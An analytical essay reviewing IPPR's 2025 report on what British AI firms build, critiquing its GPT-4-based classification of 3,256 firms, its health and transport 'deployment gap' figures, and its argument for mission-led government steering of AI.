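# IPPR's report on the direction of AI innovation in the UK

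## What the report is and the idea behind it

In April 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, published a study of what British artificial intelligence (AI) companies use the technology for. In *The direction of AI innovation in the UK*, Carsten Jung and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan (2025) sorted 3,256 firms by what their products are for and found that 85 per cent sell general improvements to business processes. Only 15 per cent work on a specific problem in a specific sector. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan see a risk that faster adoption of AI will do little for living standards or for the broad social goals, called missions, that the government had set itself. They want ministers to track what firms use AI for, break the missions down into specific problems, and use grants and public purchasing to reward companies that work on them.

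IPPR is an independent charity that calls itself "the progressive policy think tank". It argued early for the minimum wage and proposed a windfall tax on energy companies, so a recommendation that the state should do more is consistent with its past positions. Jung heads IPPR's work on AI. He spent six years at the Bank of England, where he led its work on regulating AI, according to the biography in IPPR's *Carsten Jung on BBC Newsnight discussing interest rates*. Srinivasa Desikan, who trained in computational social science, was a senior research fellow at IPPR. He has since moved to the Autonomy Institute and begun a doctorate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile, *Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan*.

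### Direction as distinct from speed

The direction of innovation means which problems people develop and use a technology to solve, as distinct from how fast the technology improves or how widely it spreads. Two countries could adopt AI at the same pace, with one using it mostly to answer customer queries with fewer staff and the other mostly to find people at risk of diabetes before they fall ill. A survey that counted only the firms using AI would not show this difference. The distinction matters most for what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that knowing they are in use reveals little about their effects.

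*The new politics of AI* (Jung, February 2025) uses the history of the car to explain why early choices of direction matter. As car ownership rose from the 1920s, planners, politicians and business interests reshaped Western cities to make room for cars. Los Angeles built highways that broke up established neighbourhoods, commercial centres moved to the suburbs, and distances grew too long to walk. Jung grants that cars also brought growth and social progress, but he agrees with the historian Lewis Mumford that better planning at the start would have made cities permanently better. The mechanism is path dependency. Once homes, shops and roads are all designed around the car, each new decision has to fit the earlier ones, and going back becomes very expensive. Jung expects something similar with AI, because organisations are now choosing the infrastructure and designs they will build their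 work around.

The example is good evidence that early choices last, but weaker evidence that governments would choose well, since public officials also steered Los Angeles towards the car when they built its highways. Jung complains that they consulted and forecast too little. That is a reason to steer with more care and more public debate, and much of his paper is about how such a debate might work.

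### How IPPR arrived at the argument

The idea predates Jung's name for it. In October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2023) published *Artificial intelligence for public value creation*. They objected that the agenda covered only a narrow set of harms. They wrote that "policy can steer the direction of innovation" and that governments should work out what they wanted AI to do for public health, jobs and public services. They pointed to renewable energy, where subsidies already encourage companies to build what the state wants. They also cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that tax systems favour automation over employment and that governments could change them to favour employment.

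The 2023 paper's two other main proposals were a tougher competition policy and an "Advanced AI Monitoring Hub". The hub would query AI companies' usage data much as financial supervisors examine banks' mortgage books, a model Jung knew from his previous job. One reason for the hub was that nobody outside the companies knew what people were using advanced AI for, leaving regulators and the public, in the paper's words, "completely in the dark".

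Their next paper, *Transformed by AI* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2024), examined one question of direction, the effect on jobs. Employers can use AI to do a worker's tasks in the worker's place (automation) or to make the worker more productive (augmentation). Jung and Srinivasa Desikan took 22,000 tasks from across the UK economy and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether a person could do each one at least 50 per cent faster with its help. They checked a sample of the answers and agreed with 87 per cent of them for AI as it then stood, and with 76 per cent for AI that firms had connected to their own data and allowed to act, for instance by placing orders. On this measure, AI could already speed up 11 per cent of tasks, weighted by hours worked, and the share rose to 59 per cent with the deeper kind of use.

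The authors then worked out what would follow if firms used AI in that deeper way wherever they could:

| Scenario | What the authors assume | Jobs lost | Extra output a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | Output stays the same and fewer people produce it | 7.9 million | None |
| Central | Jobs with more than 40 per cent of tasks exposed to AI disappear; workers in the rest produce more | 4.4 million | £144 billion |
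| Full augmentation | Everyone keeps their job and demand rises to absorb the extra output | None | £306 billion |

The last figure comes from IPPR's press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI unless government acts* (2024); the figure in the paper is £305 billion, or 13.4 per cent of GDP.

The authors offer the three scenarios as tools for thinking, not forecasts, and describe full displacement as an extreme case for illustration. All three use the same technology and list of tasks, but make different assumptions about demand and who keeps their job. The displacement scenario shows no growth because the authors hold output fixed. Under augmentation, they assume customers buy everything that faster workers produce, so no jobs are lost, though they doubt that demand for, say, marketing copy would grow that much. The range of results shows how much could depend on how firms use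 AI, but doesn't indicate how likely each outcome is or how far policy could change it.

IPPR has sometimes been less careful with these numbers. In its 2024 press release, it called the worst case "a real possibility" if government did nothing. In the summary of their 2025 report, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that wide adoption of existing models could "help raise growth by 13 per cent", without adding that this figure is the top of the range and refers to a one-off rise in the level of GDP, not its growth rate.

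### Acceleration, safety and direction

By February 2025 Jung was calling this position "directionism". He compares it with two kinds of AI policy that governments already pursue, and the April report repeats the comparison in a table. Accelerationism means making AI better, cheaper and more widely used, with little preference about what people use it for; his example is the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. "AI safety-ism" means avoiding clearly identified risks, as the European Union's AI Act does by requiring companies to test for bias and error. Directionism means giving firms incentives to work on important social problems; the table's example is setting missions and milestones in preventive health or climate.

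Jung does not want directionism to replace the other two. The table's examples of acceleration and safety are real programmes and laws, while its example of direction is a proposal. Jung has to look outside AI for working precedents, such as the clean-energy tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act or the European Union's target of 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030. He finds most such schemes too small, or too thinly spread, to match the ambition of the American space programme that inspired many of them.

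Jung argues that a country like Britain can steer AI even though a handful of companies in a few countries build the leading models, because a model creates value only in combination with other things. These include knowledge of a field, customer relationships, infrastructure and skills. The UK is strong in the life sciences, for example, and a firm there can apply someone else's model to problems it understands well. These complements are scarce and many are local, so a government can influence how people apply AI without controlling the companies that develop it.

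### Which uses to steer

Jung thinks government should direct some uses of AI but not others, depending on whether society has a clear objective for the use and whether firms are already working towards it.

He would rely on existing regulators where business activity already fits the public good reasonably well. He includes customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority already have wide powers. He would use missions where the objective is clear but progress has stalled. His main example is preventing illness. Every G7 government wants people to live longer in good health, yet investment in health AI goes mostly to screening and treatment.

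The remaining uses could change society before anyone has agreed on what they want from them. Jung's leading example is AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. In 2024, the companion service Replika had 30 million users and Character.AI had 20 million. For all these uses, he recommends slowing the rollout, trying products out and adjusting. He compares this to a regulatory "sandbox", a trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, but on a larger scale and with ordinary users from the start. He admits that this conflicts with how quickly technology companies like to release products. He suggests monitoring and reporting, but names no legal power that would let a government hold a product back.

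This sorting affects how to read the 85 per cent. Better customer engagement is one of the most common things general AI products offer, and Jung's own scheme puts customer-service chatbots among the uses that need no mission. If there is a failure, then, it lies in how few firms work on problems like prevention, not in the large number of general products. Jung went further when the April report came out, complaining in the press release, IPPR's *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms* (2025), that "too many companies are focussed on generic process improvements". That claim assumes that the talent and money now going into general products would otherwise go into harder problems.

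Some people would reject steering AI innovation at all. Jung cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI companies to build as fast and aggressively as they can. Jung agrees that markets are enough in many areas, though not in public health, and he expects political disputes to continue over which areas need steering.

### Missions and the Action Plan

A mission is a broad social goal that government sets to guide policy across departments. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has done much to popularise the approach, and its best-known example is the Apollo programme. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the moon and bringing him home by the end of the decade. He set a goal rather than choosing an industry to support. NASA received 0.7 per cent of GDP in the 1960s, and the work involved universities and companies as different as Boeing and IBM.

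Longer healthy life is a harder goal to tackle than a moon landing, because it depends on what people eat, where they work and how they spend their childhood. Jung therefore breaks a mission on healthy life expectancy into narrower aims, such as childhood health, and then into targets specific enough for a company to design a product around, such as cutting childhood obesity by 25 per cent by 2035. He accepts that better AI will often not be enough to reach such targets, and that other measures, such as community health centres, would also be needed.

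Britain already had missions of a sort. Keir Starmer launched five for the Labour Party in February 2023, according to the Institute for Government's *Mission-driven government*, and took them into office when Labour won the 2024 election. They were the highest sustained economic growth in the G7, zero-carbon electricity by 2030, a reformed health service with less health inequality, safer streets, and fewer barriers to opportunity. IPPR wrote its 2025 papers for Starmer's government, before Andy Burnham succeeded him as prime minister in July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *UK leader Burnham gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters*).

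Starmer's government set out its approach to AI in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Jung welcomed the plan in IPPR's *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step towards turning economic stagnation into growth* (2025), a statement from the day of the announcement, saying ministers had "fired the starting gun on giving AI deployment more strategic direction". Less than a month later he used it as his example of accelerationism. The plan supports both readings, because it calls for an AI lead for each mission and for national AI tenders with a mission focus but, on IPPR's account, is mainly about removing barriers to adoption across the economy. By April Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had concluded that it "hints at" aligning AI with the missions, and they present their recommendations as a way of building on it.

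Many of the public bodies needed to do so already existed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published the plan, ran AI policy at the time. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the country's largest public funder of research and innovation, and its subsidiary Innovate UK gives grants to companies. The state-owned British Business Bank finances smaller firms and is the largest domestic investor in UK venture capital. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan think these bodies have the right tools but use them without enough strategic direction.

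To steer AI firms, though, officials would need to know where those firms were already heading. DSIT's survey of the AI sector covered industries and technologies, so it might show that a company worked in "health and wellness" but not what problem its product solved. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan built their database to supply that information, about eighteen months after they first made the case for steering.

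## How the database sorts AI firms and what it found

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan started with WAIfinder, a directory of British AI organisations that UKRI compiles from its own records and outside sources such as Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups. UKRI defines AI broadly, so work on robotics, augmented reality or driverless vehicles can be enough to qualify. Most entries give little more than a short description and a location. The authors then looked for organisations missing from sectors such as climate, health and retail, and added 63, including Palantir, IBM, Alibaba Cloud and Google Health. Every firm has an office in the UK, though its headquarters may be elsewhere.

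The list covers organisations that present AI as part of what they offer. It leaves out the much larger number of businesses that use AI without advertising it, such as a supermarket that uses it to forecast sales.

The report's summary gives a total of 3,256 firms, but its appendix gives 3,334 entities, of which 3,150 were still trading and formed the basis of the analysis. IPPR does not reconcile these totals, but the difference hardly affects the percentages. For example, 15 per cent is 488 firms out of 3,256 and about 473 out of 3,150.

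### Reading the firms with language models

The authors used language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, to find out what each product was for. A language model alone relies on its training data, which may have little or outdated information about a small company. The authors therefore used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant pages and passes them to the model to write from. They did this through Perplexity, an AI search company. A model then sorted the material on each firm into fixed fields, such as its sectors, customers and any public funding.

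GPT-4 judged whether each firm's product solves a narrowly defined problem or improves common processes, and whether the firm sells to one sector or many. This gives a grid with four cells. The analytics and damp examples below come from the report, and the other two are invented.

| | Many sectors | One sector |
|---|---|---|
| General application | Analytics to improve business processes | A customer-service chatbot for banks |
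| Specific application | Software that spots forged invoices in any industry | Damp detection in homes |

The authors present their results in four categories that do not match these cells: AI consulting, general solutions, general solutions in specific sectors, and specific solutions in specific sectors. The grid has no cell for consultancies, which help other businesses adopt AI and make up about 18 per cent of firms. None of the four categories covers the forged-invoice product. Only firms like the damp detector's maker count towards the 15 per cent, so the 85 per cent probably includes some companies that solve a specific problem for customers in several industries.

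### What the database found

Each firm counts once, so a start-up with two employees weighs as much as IBM. About 70 per cent of the firms work in what the authors call the knowledge economy, which includes professional services, finance, and information and communication, as well as health and life sciences. The authors take this as a sign that AI is only slowly reaching other industries. However, a firm can appear under several sectors and business functions, and the largest cell in the chart of sectors against functions holds 1,523 firms, nearly half the database. Many companies evidently advertise to almost everyone, so the chart shows where they hope to sell, which may not be where they have customers.

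The authors also looked at which parts of a business the products serve, and software engineering was the most common. Product development and research accounted for 15 per cent of applications according to the text, or 18 per cent according to the chart's title. This 15 per cent is separate from the 15 per cent of firms with specific solutions, but the authors use both to argue that AI companies mostly make existing work more efficient.

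About 59 per cent of firms target other businesses, around a quarter target government and about 15 per cent target consumers. Fewer than half state that they are working on their own AI model, and about four in ten give no information. Since a company with its own model has good reason to advertise it, the authors infer that most firms may be building on models from companies such as OpenAI. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on missing information. A product built on another company's model can also still be specialised. For example, CUBE, a British firm in the database, uses models like GPT to summarise financial regulations.

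About 22 per cent of firms had received public money. The rate was about a quarter among firms focused on a particular sector, whether their product was specific or general, and 8 per cent among those with a very broad focus. If every firm belongs to one of these two groups, sector-focused firms must make up roughly 80 per cent of the database to produce the 22 per cent average. If consultancies belong to neither group, the share would be lower, but still over half unless consultancies received public money far more often than other firms.

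The chart of funding by sector contains an obvious mistake. According to its title, about four in five firms working on climate and education had received public funding, but the axis ends at 40 per cent. The authors may have meant two in five.

### How far errors could move the 15 per cent

The authors checked the web material for 50 firms. They found that the system had used the sources a person would find with an ordinary search, and that its summaries were accurate. They acknowledge that this was not a full test and call their findings "indicative and experimental, rather than conclusive".

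Finding no errors in a sample of 50 summaries does not rule out a true error rate of up to about 6 per cent. If 6 per cent of all the summaries were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The true rate could be even higher if the firms were not chosen at random.

More importantly, the check did not cover where GPT-4 placed each firm on the grid. The authors disagreed with at least 13 per cent of GPT-4's answers in their 2024 study of work tasks. They give no such figure for the grid, nor the instructions GPT-4 received for it.

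Out of every 1,000 firms, GPT-4 called 850 general and 150 specific. If one label in ten were wrong in each group, 85 of the "general" firms would really be specific and 15 of the "specific" firms would really be general. The true number of specific firms would then be 150 − 15 + 85 = 220, or 22 per cent. The number rises because the general group is so much larger. The true share could also be lower than 15 per cent. If GPT-4 were right about every firm it called general but wrong about a third of those it called specific, the true share would be 10 per cent.

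The first kind of error seems more likely, because a small company has a commercial reason to describe a narrow product in broad terms. Even so, GPT-4 would have to be wrong about roughly two in five of the firms it called general before specific firms made up half the total. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most firms sell something general, but the press release's figure of "one in seven" is more precise than the method allows.

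With a larger set of hand-labelled examples, even a few hundred randomly chosen firms, IPPR could have estimated how often GPT-4 put firms in the wrong part of the grid and corrected the 15 per cent figure. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) examined whether start-ups used AI to discover new things or to optimise existing processes. For that study, researchers labelled 1,000 randomly chosen job adverts, news articles and social media posts by hand, then used the labels to train software to classify others.

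### Specific, socially useful and augmenting

Even a perfectly accurate grid would measure only how specific a product is, not whether it benefits society or whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive. Five products show that these three properties can vary independently. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan discuss three of them: damp detection; AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence; and Synthesia, a British company whose software turns text into video for training and marketing. The other two, an advertising tool and a hospital tool, are hypothetical.

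| Product | Specific? | Socially useful? | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp detection in homes | Yes | Yes, if landlords act on it | Could replace an inspection or help a surveyor |
| AlphaFold | Yes | Yes, for biology and drug research | Replaces some laboratory work and helps biologists |
| Synthesia | Probably not | Depends on the video | Could replace a film crew or help a trainer who never had one |
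| A tool that sets bids for shoe shops' online adverts | Yes | Hardly | Mostly replaces routine work |
| A general note-taking tool, used in a hospital | No | Yes, if doctors spend more time with patients | Helps doctors and may replace typists |

Some of these answers are debatable, but a product's entry in the first column does not reliably predict its entries in the other two. IPPR's 15 per cent would include the shoe-shop tool but not the hospital's note-taker.

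IPPR focuses on specific products because it hypothesizes that they can transform a field sooner. Its evidence is AlphaFold, which solved a 50-year-old scientific problem that had held up work on disease and new drugs. But AlphaFold is exceptional, so it provides little evidence about the typical firm in the specific group. IPPR also gives a good counterexample in electricity, a very general technology. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, but output rose sharply once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

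IPPR blurred these distinctions in its press release. It said that only 15 per cent of firms focus on "specific societal problems", although GPT-4's grid did not test whether a problem mattered to society. It also said that the other 85 per cent "do not focus on specific problems or specific sectors". Yet that 85 per cent includes general solutions in specific sectors, which the funding figures suggest is the largest category in the group.

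The errors then spread to The Fintech Times' *Are UK AI firms Wasting Time Focusing on Generic Solutions*, in which the journalist Tom Bleach repeated that just 15 per cent of firms were working on societal problems. Joe Davies, founder of the marketing platform fatjoe, told Bleach that IPPR's findings were no surprise because too many AI companies were working on "narrow-use cases". IPPR had drawn the opposite conclusion from its database, complaining that too few products were narrow.

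### The missing result on automation

IPPR also wrote in the press release that too many firms were making back-office work more efficient in ways that "could reduce head count" in marketing, customer management and administration. The report gives the example of Octopus Energy, a British energy supplier that uses ChatGPT to handle 44 per cent of its customer inquiries, the work of about 250 people. But Octopus is a user of AI, so its case is not evidence of how many AI sellers design their products to replace staff.

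The authors list an "augmenting versus automating score" among the fields they collected for each firm, but they publish no result from it and do not explain how they calculated it. The report therefore does not support any claim about how many British AI firms aim to replace workers, or about whether firms making general products do so more than those making specific ones.

The closest study of start-ups is *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which covers companies backed by the American investor Y Combinator. Its researchers used a small OpenAI model to pick out 1,723 companies working with AI, then asked the same model whether each company's product applied to each job task in a database. The database also records which tasks workers would like AI to take over. Matching products to tasks improves on IPPR's method because it could show whether start-ups are working on those tasks. It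 doesn't show whether a particular product replaces the worker or helps.

Patents also give evidence of what inventors intend. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) summarises an analysis of 24,758 AI patents filed over a decade. The researchers concluded that automation dominates. Most of the patents matched tasks that people do alone, and hardly any supported people working together. The type of task is only indirect evidence of automation, however, because an invention for solitary work may still help the person doing it.

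Studies of how people actually use AI give widely varying answers, even with data from a single company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has classified large numbers of conversations by whether the user handed over a task or worked through it with the model. The results depend on how people reach Claude and on which behaviour counts as automation:

- In conversations on Claude's own website and app, 57 per cent were augmenting and 43 per cent automating, according to *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025).
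- When businesses connected Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of the exchanges were automating and only 12 per cent augmenting, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025).
- A reanalysis of 3,364 patterns of use from Anthropic's data, *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), gives 79 per cent augmenting and 21 per cent automating. It counts "feedback loops", in which output goes through repeated rounds of correction, as augmenting. Moving that one category to the other side would leave augmentation at 46 per cent.

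The second result is the most relevant to IPPR's firms, many of which probably build products on other companies' models in this way. It suggests that the unpublished score might have leaned towards automation. But it covers one supplier's customers around the world, and automating a task does not necessarily eliminate a job. A person may also check the output later, which Anthropic cannot see.

### What buyers use AI for

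DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* looks at the demand side of the market. It surveyed 3,500 private businesses by telephone between February and May 2025, as IPPR's report came out. Only 16 per cent used AI, and 80 per cent neither used it nor planned to. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, 72 per cent named marketing as an area for it, the same share named administration, and 64 per cent named IT. Asked why they were adopting or expanding AI, 65 per cent said efficiency or productivity and 12 per cent said cutting costs. Use was highest in information and communication, at 43 per cent, which fits IPPR's finding that sellers cluster around knowledge work.

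Adoption has since grown quickly. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) draws on interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI had doubled to 32 per cent. Administration was now the most common use, at 81 per cent of users and planned users. Only 14 per cent of businesses considered AI highly or critically important to their operations.

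The most recent figures are in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). By June 2026, about 35 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from 12 per cent in late 2023. Of the businesses using AI, close to 60 per cent used it to improve their operations, far fewer used it to develop new products or enter new markets, and only 10 per cent used it extensively.

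All these adoption rates depend on whom the survey asks and what it counts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, about twice the ONS figure for Britain. The ONS suggests that executives take a broader view of what their firm is doing.

Neither survey found large job losses. The ONS found that 6 per cent of firms using AI to improve operations had reduced their headcount as a result, 1 per cent had increased it and 63 per cent reported no change. About one business in ten said it was automating or replacing roles. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment over the previous three years, though on average they expected AI to cut it by 0.7 per cent over the next three. IPPR's warning about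 headcount may still prove right, but the effect was small by mid-2026.

The surveys support IPPR's central finding. Businesses buy AI mainly to improve what they already do, and AI firms mostly sell tools for doing that. This also complicates the claim in IPPR's press release headline that the industry "lacks purpose". Companies selling general tools appear to be meeting existing demand, so persuading them to work on harder problems would require customers who want those problems solved. For many of the government's missions, the obvious customers are hospitals, schools and councils. Both the DSIT and ONS surveys leave out public administration and state-run health and education, so they cannot show what those customers want.

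## Deployment gaps in health and transport, and the case for steering

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan looked more closely at health and transport to see what specialised AI firms are trying to achieve. In each they found what they call a deployment gap, an area where AI could bring high social returns but few firms are working. The gaps are preventing illness in health, and helping people get around without a car while cutting carbon emissions in transport. They use these gaps to argue that government should steer AI.

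### Grouping firms by the problem they solve

IPPR gave a language model the material collected on each company and asked for a one-sentence summary of the business, naming the problem the firm was trying to solve and what was special about its solution. IPPR then used clustering, which groups similar items, to sort these sentences into categories, and adjusted some of the results by hand. The report does not give the number of firms moved or the rules followed.

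The one-sentence limit forces a choice when a product does several things. Suppose a company sells a wristband that tracks the blood pressure of people at risk of a stroke. The model could describe this as monitoring patients or as preventing strokes, and the firm's category would depend on the wording.

### Prevention in health

The health table covers 200 firms whose products are specifically for healthcare. Diagnosis is the largest category, with 48 firms, followed by drug discovery with 32. Prevention, treatment and operational efficiency have 24 each, or 12 per cent. Fewer firms work on remote monitoring (18), surgery (12), mental health treatment (10), patient engagement (6) and access for underserved groups (2). IPPR found no firm working on community health systems, in which local organisations would share data and coordinate their efforts to keep people well.

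These figures have some problems. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that about two thirds of the applications are for better diagnosis, drugs and treatment, but those categories make up only 52 per cent. Adding surgery and mental health treatment gives 63 per cent, which may be what they meant. Every count is an even number and the total is exactly 200, so Jung and Srinivasa Desikan may have calculated the counts from rounded percentages. The table also leaves out general products that hospitals and other organisations buy. They note that operational efficiency would be the largest category if these were included.

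IPPR's interest in prevention comes from its commission on health. The commission's final report, *Our greatest asset* (2024), argued that Britain should replace a "sickness model", which treats health as a personal responsibility until someone falls ill, with a "health creation system" that works through jobs, schools and neighbourhoods. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan point out that the NHS treats a hospital patient for a few weeks or months, while people spend 90,000 hours at work and 14,000 at school. Labour's health mission also aimed to halve the gap in healthy life expectancy between English regions, which better hospital care alone is unlikely to achieve.

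IPPR uses two companies to illustrate what it wants. Health Navigator predicts which people are likely to end up in hospital. IPPR would like to connect these predictions to workplace wellness programmes, schools and community services, so that someone could act on them early. EatingAI, founded at University College London in 2019, recommends food and counts calories. IPPR calls it promising but thinks products like it rely too much on individual effort, since unhealthy food would still be cheap and heavily advertised.

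This makes the 12 per cent an awkward measure of the gap. EatingAI presumably counts as preventive, yet IPPR doesn't think more firms like it would be enough, and no firms are working on the community systems IPPR most wants to see.

The boundary between prevention and diagnosis is also debatable. IPPR uses Kheiron Medical Technologies, whose software finds breast cancer in mammograms, as an example of diagnosis. But medical bodies often discuss early detection and prevention together, as the Academy of Medical Sciences does in *Shifting left to prevention* (2026).

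### Access in transport

The transport table covers 211 firms. The largest categories are autonomous vehicles (32), operational efficiency (29), data management (27), security (26) and logistics (25). Jung and Srinivasa Desikan judge that only 9 per cent of the firms are mission-aligned, meaning they directly help to deliver one of the government's missions. Labour had no separate mission for transport, so the report uses a line from its clean-energy mission, which promised an "efficient, integrated and affordable transport system" with lower emissions.

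They suggest three uses of AI that would serve this aim:

- on-demand public transport for places that ordinary buses serve badly
- journeys that combine several kinds of transport, planned and paid for in one place
- joint planning of housing and transport

The matching categories in the table contain 0, 2 and 5 firms, or 3 per cent of the total. The report does not identify the categories behind its published figure of 9 per cent, but adding the 12 firms in traffic management, some of which work on public transport, gives 19 firms and matches that figure.

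IPPR evidently left out autonomous vehicles. It worries that driverless cars could encourage longer commutes and urban sprawl, raise emissions and be too expensive for people on low incomes, but accepts that they could also help people who cannot get around now. An elderly villager who no longer drives would benefit a great deal from a shared driverless minibus. Whether an autonomous-vehicle firm serves the mission therefore depends largely on future transport policy, which cannot be learned from a description of the firm.

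The shares change considerably with the definition:

| Field | Categories counted as serving the mission | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Prevention only (IPPR's figure) | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Health | Prevention and remote monitoring | 42 of 200 | 21% |
| Health | Prevention, remote monitoring and all diagnosis | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| Transport | Land use and multi-modal travel | 7 of 211 | 3% |
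| Transport | The same, with traffic management (IPPR's figure) | 19 of 211 | 9% |
| Transport | The same, with autonomous vehicles as well | 51 of 211 | 24% |

The 45 per cent is an upper limit, because many diagnostic tools are for people who are already ill. Most firms fall outside the mission on every definition, so IPPR is right about the general pattern. Its exact percentages depend on judgements that others could reasonably make differently. For example, it classes fuel-saving software as operational efficiency, although saving fuel also cuts emissions.

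### The argument for steering

Getting from these tables to a case for government action takes four premises. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan do not list them, but their argument needs all of them:

1. Few firms are working on the problem.
2. Solving it would have high social value.
3. Markets will not fill the gap without help.
4. Government can identify the gap and correct it.

The database supports only the claim that few firms are working on the problem. The other claims rest on health research, economic theory and the record of earlier government programmes.

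### What a small number of firms means

The tables count each firm once, regardless of size, so they don't measure investment or results. Software also costs little to copy. One very good system for predicting hospital admissions could serve the whole NHS, in which case 24 prevention firms might be enough.

IPPR also never says what share of health AI firms should work on prevention. The right share might be 12 per cent, or 40 per cent. To show that 12 per cent is too low, IPPR would need evidence that one more prevention firm would do more good than one more firm working on, say, cancer drugs. It describes the database as a first step and says government should collect better information. That is reasonable, but it means IPPR has identified a possible gap without measuring it.

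IPPR has since treated the result as more settled. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026) describes AI innovation in health as "still skewed" towards clinical uses in a chart heading, but the chart uses the 2025 data, so it cannot show whether anything had changed.

### Whether more AI firms would help

There is wide agreement that prevention matters. The Academy of Medical Sciences warns that healthy life expectancy is falling, and the Royal Society's *The shift to prevention* (2026) calls for a fundamental change of policy, with a role for AI and wearable devices. But the importance of a problem doesn't mean that AI companies are best placed to solve it.

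Obesity is a good example. In its ten-year health plan, *Fit for the Future* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025), the government announced a "moonshot" to end the obesity epidemic. It planned to restrict junk food advertising aimed at children, ban the sale of high-caffeine energy drinks to under-16s and make large food companies report how much healthy food they sell. None of these measures needs a new AI product. They are also close to what IPPR wants, since Jung and Srinivasa Desikan argue for changing the food on offer instead of relying on willpower.

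The services an AI product would depend on may also not exist. Powell and Jung write that a key bottleneck is the lack of community health infrastructure. They expect that adding AI to health systems that already fail to reach many disadvantaged people would widen the gap. This suggests a different explanation for the zero in the 2025 table. Companies may have avoided community health systems because they had no buyers there.

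Powell and Jung conclude that governments should build the missing services as well as encourage the technology. This is a good reply, but it changes the order of priorities. If they are right, governments should fund community health workers and local centres before giving grants to AI firms.

### Whether markets will fill the gap

IPPR's economic argument is that when a company's product prevents a stroke, the health service saves the cost of treatment, but the company earns nothing from that saving unless someone agrees to share it. A firm that helps hospitals read scans faster, by contrast, has an obvious customer. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan offer this as reasoning, without evidence that British investors have turned down prevention firms.

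The best independent evidence comes from medicine, not AI. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses data on cancer clinical trials between 1973 and 2011. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, while more than 17,000 were for recurrent cancer, where patients have very poor chances of survival. The economists suspected that time was part of the reason. A US patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file for it when they make a discovery, so a long trial leaves them much less time to sell the drug without competition. The paper compares two prostate cancer trials. A three-year trial for advanced disease had a private sponsor, while the publicly funded National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early-stage disease.

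The imbalance might simply mean that prevention is scientifically harder, so Budish and colleagues ran two further tests. For some cancers, regulators accept an earlier sign of success than longer survival, which makes trials shorter. Research on those cancers did not fall off for patients who live longer. Long delays also discouraged private funders more than public ones. Both results support the idea that companies neglect useful research because it takes too long to pay off.

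It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A diet app does not need an 18-year trial, and patents probably matter less to its maker than to a drug company. But a buyer who wants proof that an app prevents diabetes still has to wait years, whereas a hospital can quickly check whether software reads scans correctly. So firms that sell AI for prevention probably face a weaker version of the same problem.

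Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, make a broader argument that markets can push AI in the wrong direction. They are concerned with jobs, not missions, and want more AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. They give several reasons why companies may not supply it:

- Managers may choose technology that makes well-paid workers easier to replace, even if it lowers productivity, because shareholders then keep more of the profit.
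- Large AI companies have built their businesses around automation, and start-ups develop what those companies will buy.
- Much of the AI field sees its highest goal as building machines that outdo people at everything.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the three economists have little data on how strong they are. They acknowledge that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much AI work goes into automation, and they describe their evidence as anecdotal. They also consider that helpful tools may be less profitable, or that the market may catch up once the tools mature. Their paper makes it more credible that markets steer AI badly, but it doesn't show that British markets neglect prevention or rural transport.

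Several of IPPR's own examples weaken the case for steering. Factories were slow to gain from electricity, and an early survey of electrical firms would probably have found most of them selling general equipment. It would have been a mistake to conclude that electricity was developing in the wrong direction. IPPR replies that products aimed at a specific bottleneck can work sooner, and its main evidence is AlphaFold.

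General models may also do the work of specialised ones. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan quote the business professor Ethan Mollick on BloombergGPT, a model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained on its own large collection of data. GPT-4 had no special training in finance, but it generally did better, with an estimated 100 times as much computing power behind it. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan use this example to explain why small firms buy in their models. It also suggests that the number of specialised firms is a weaker measure of progress. Someone who asks a general chatbot how to lower their blood pressure is using AI for prevention, but this doesn't add a prevention firm to the database. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports that members of the public already consult chatbots about health.

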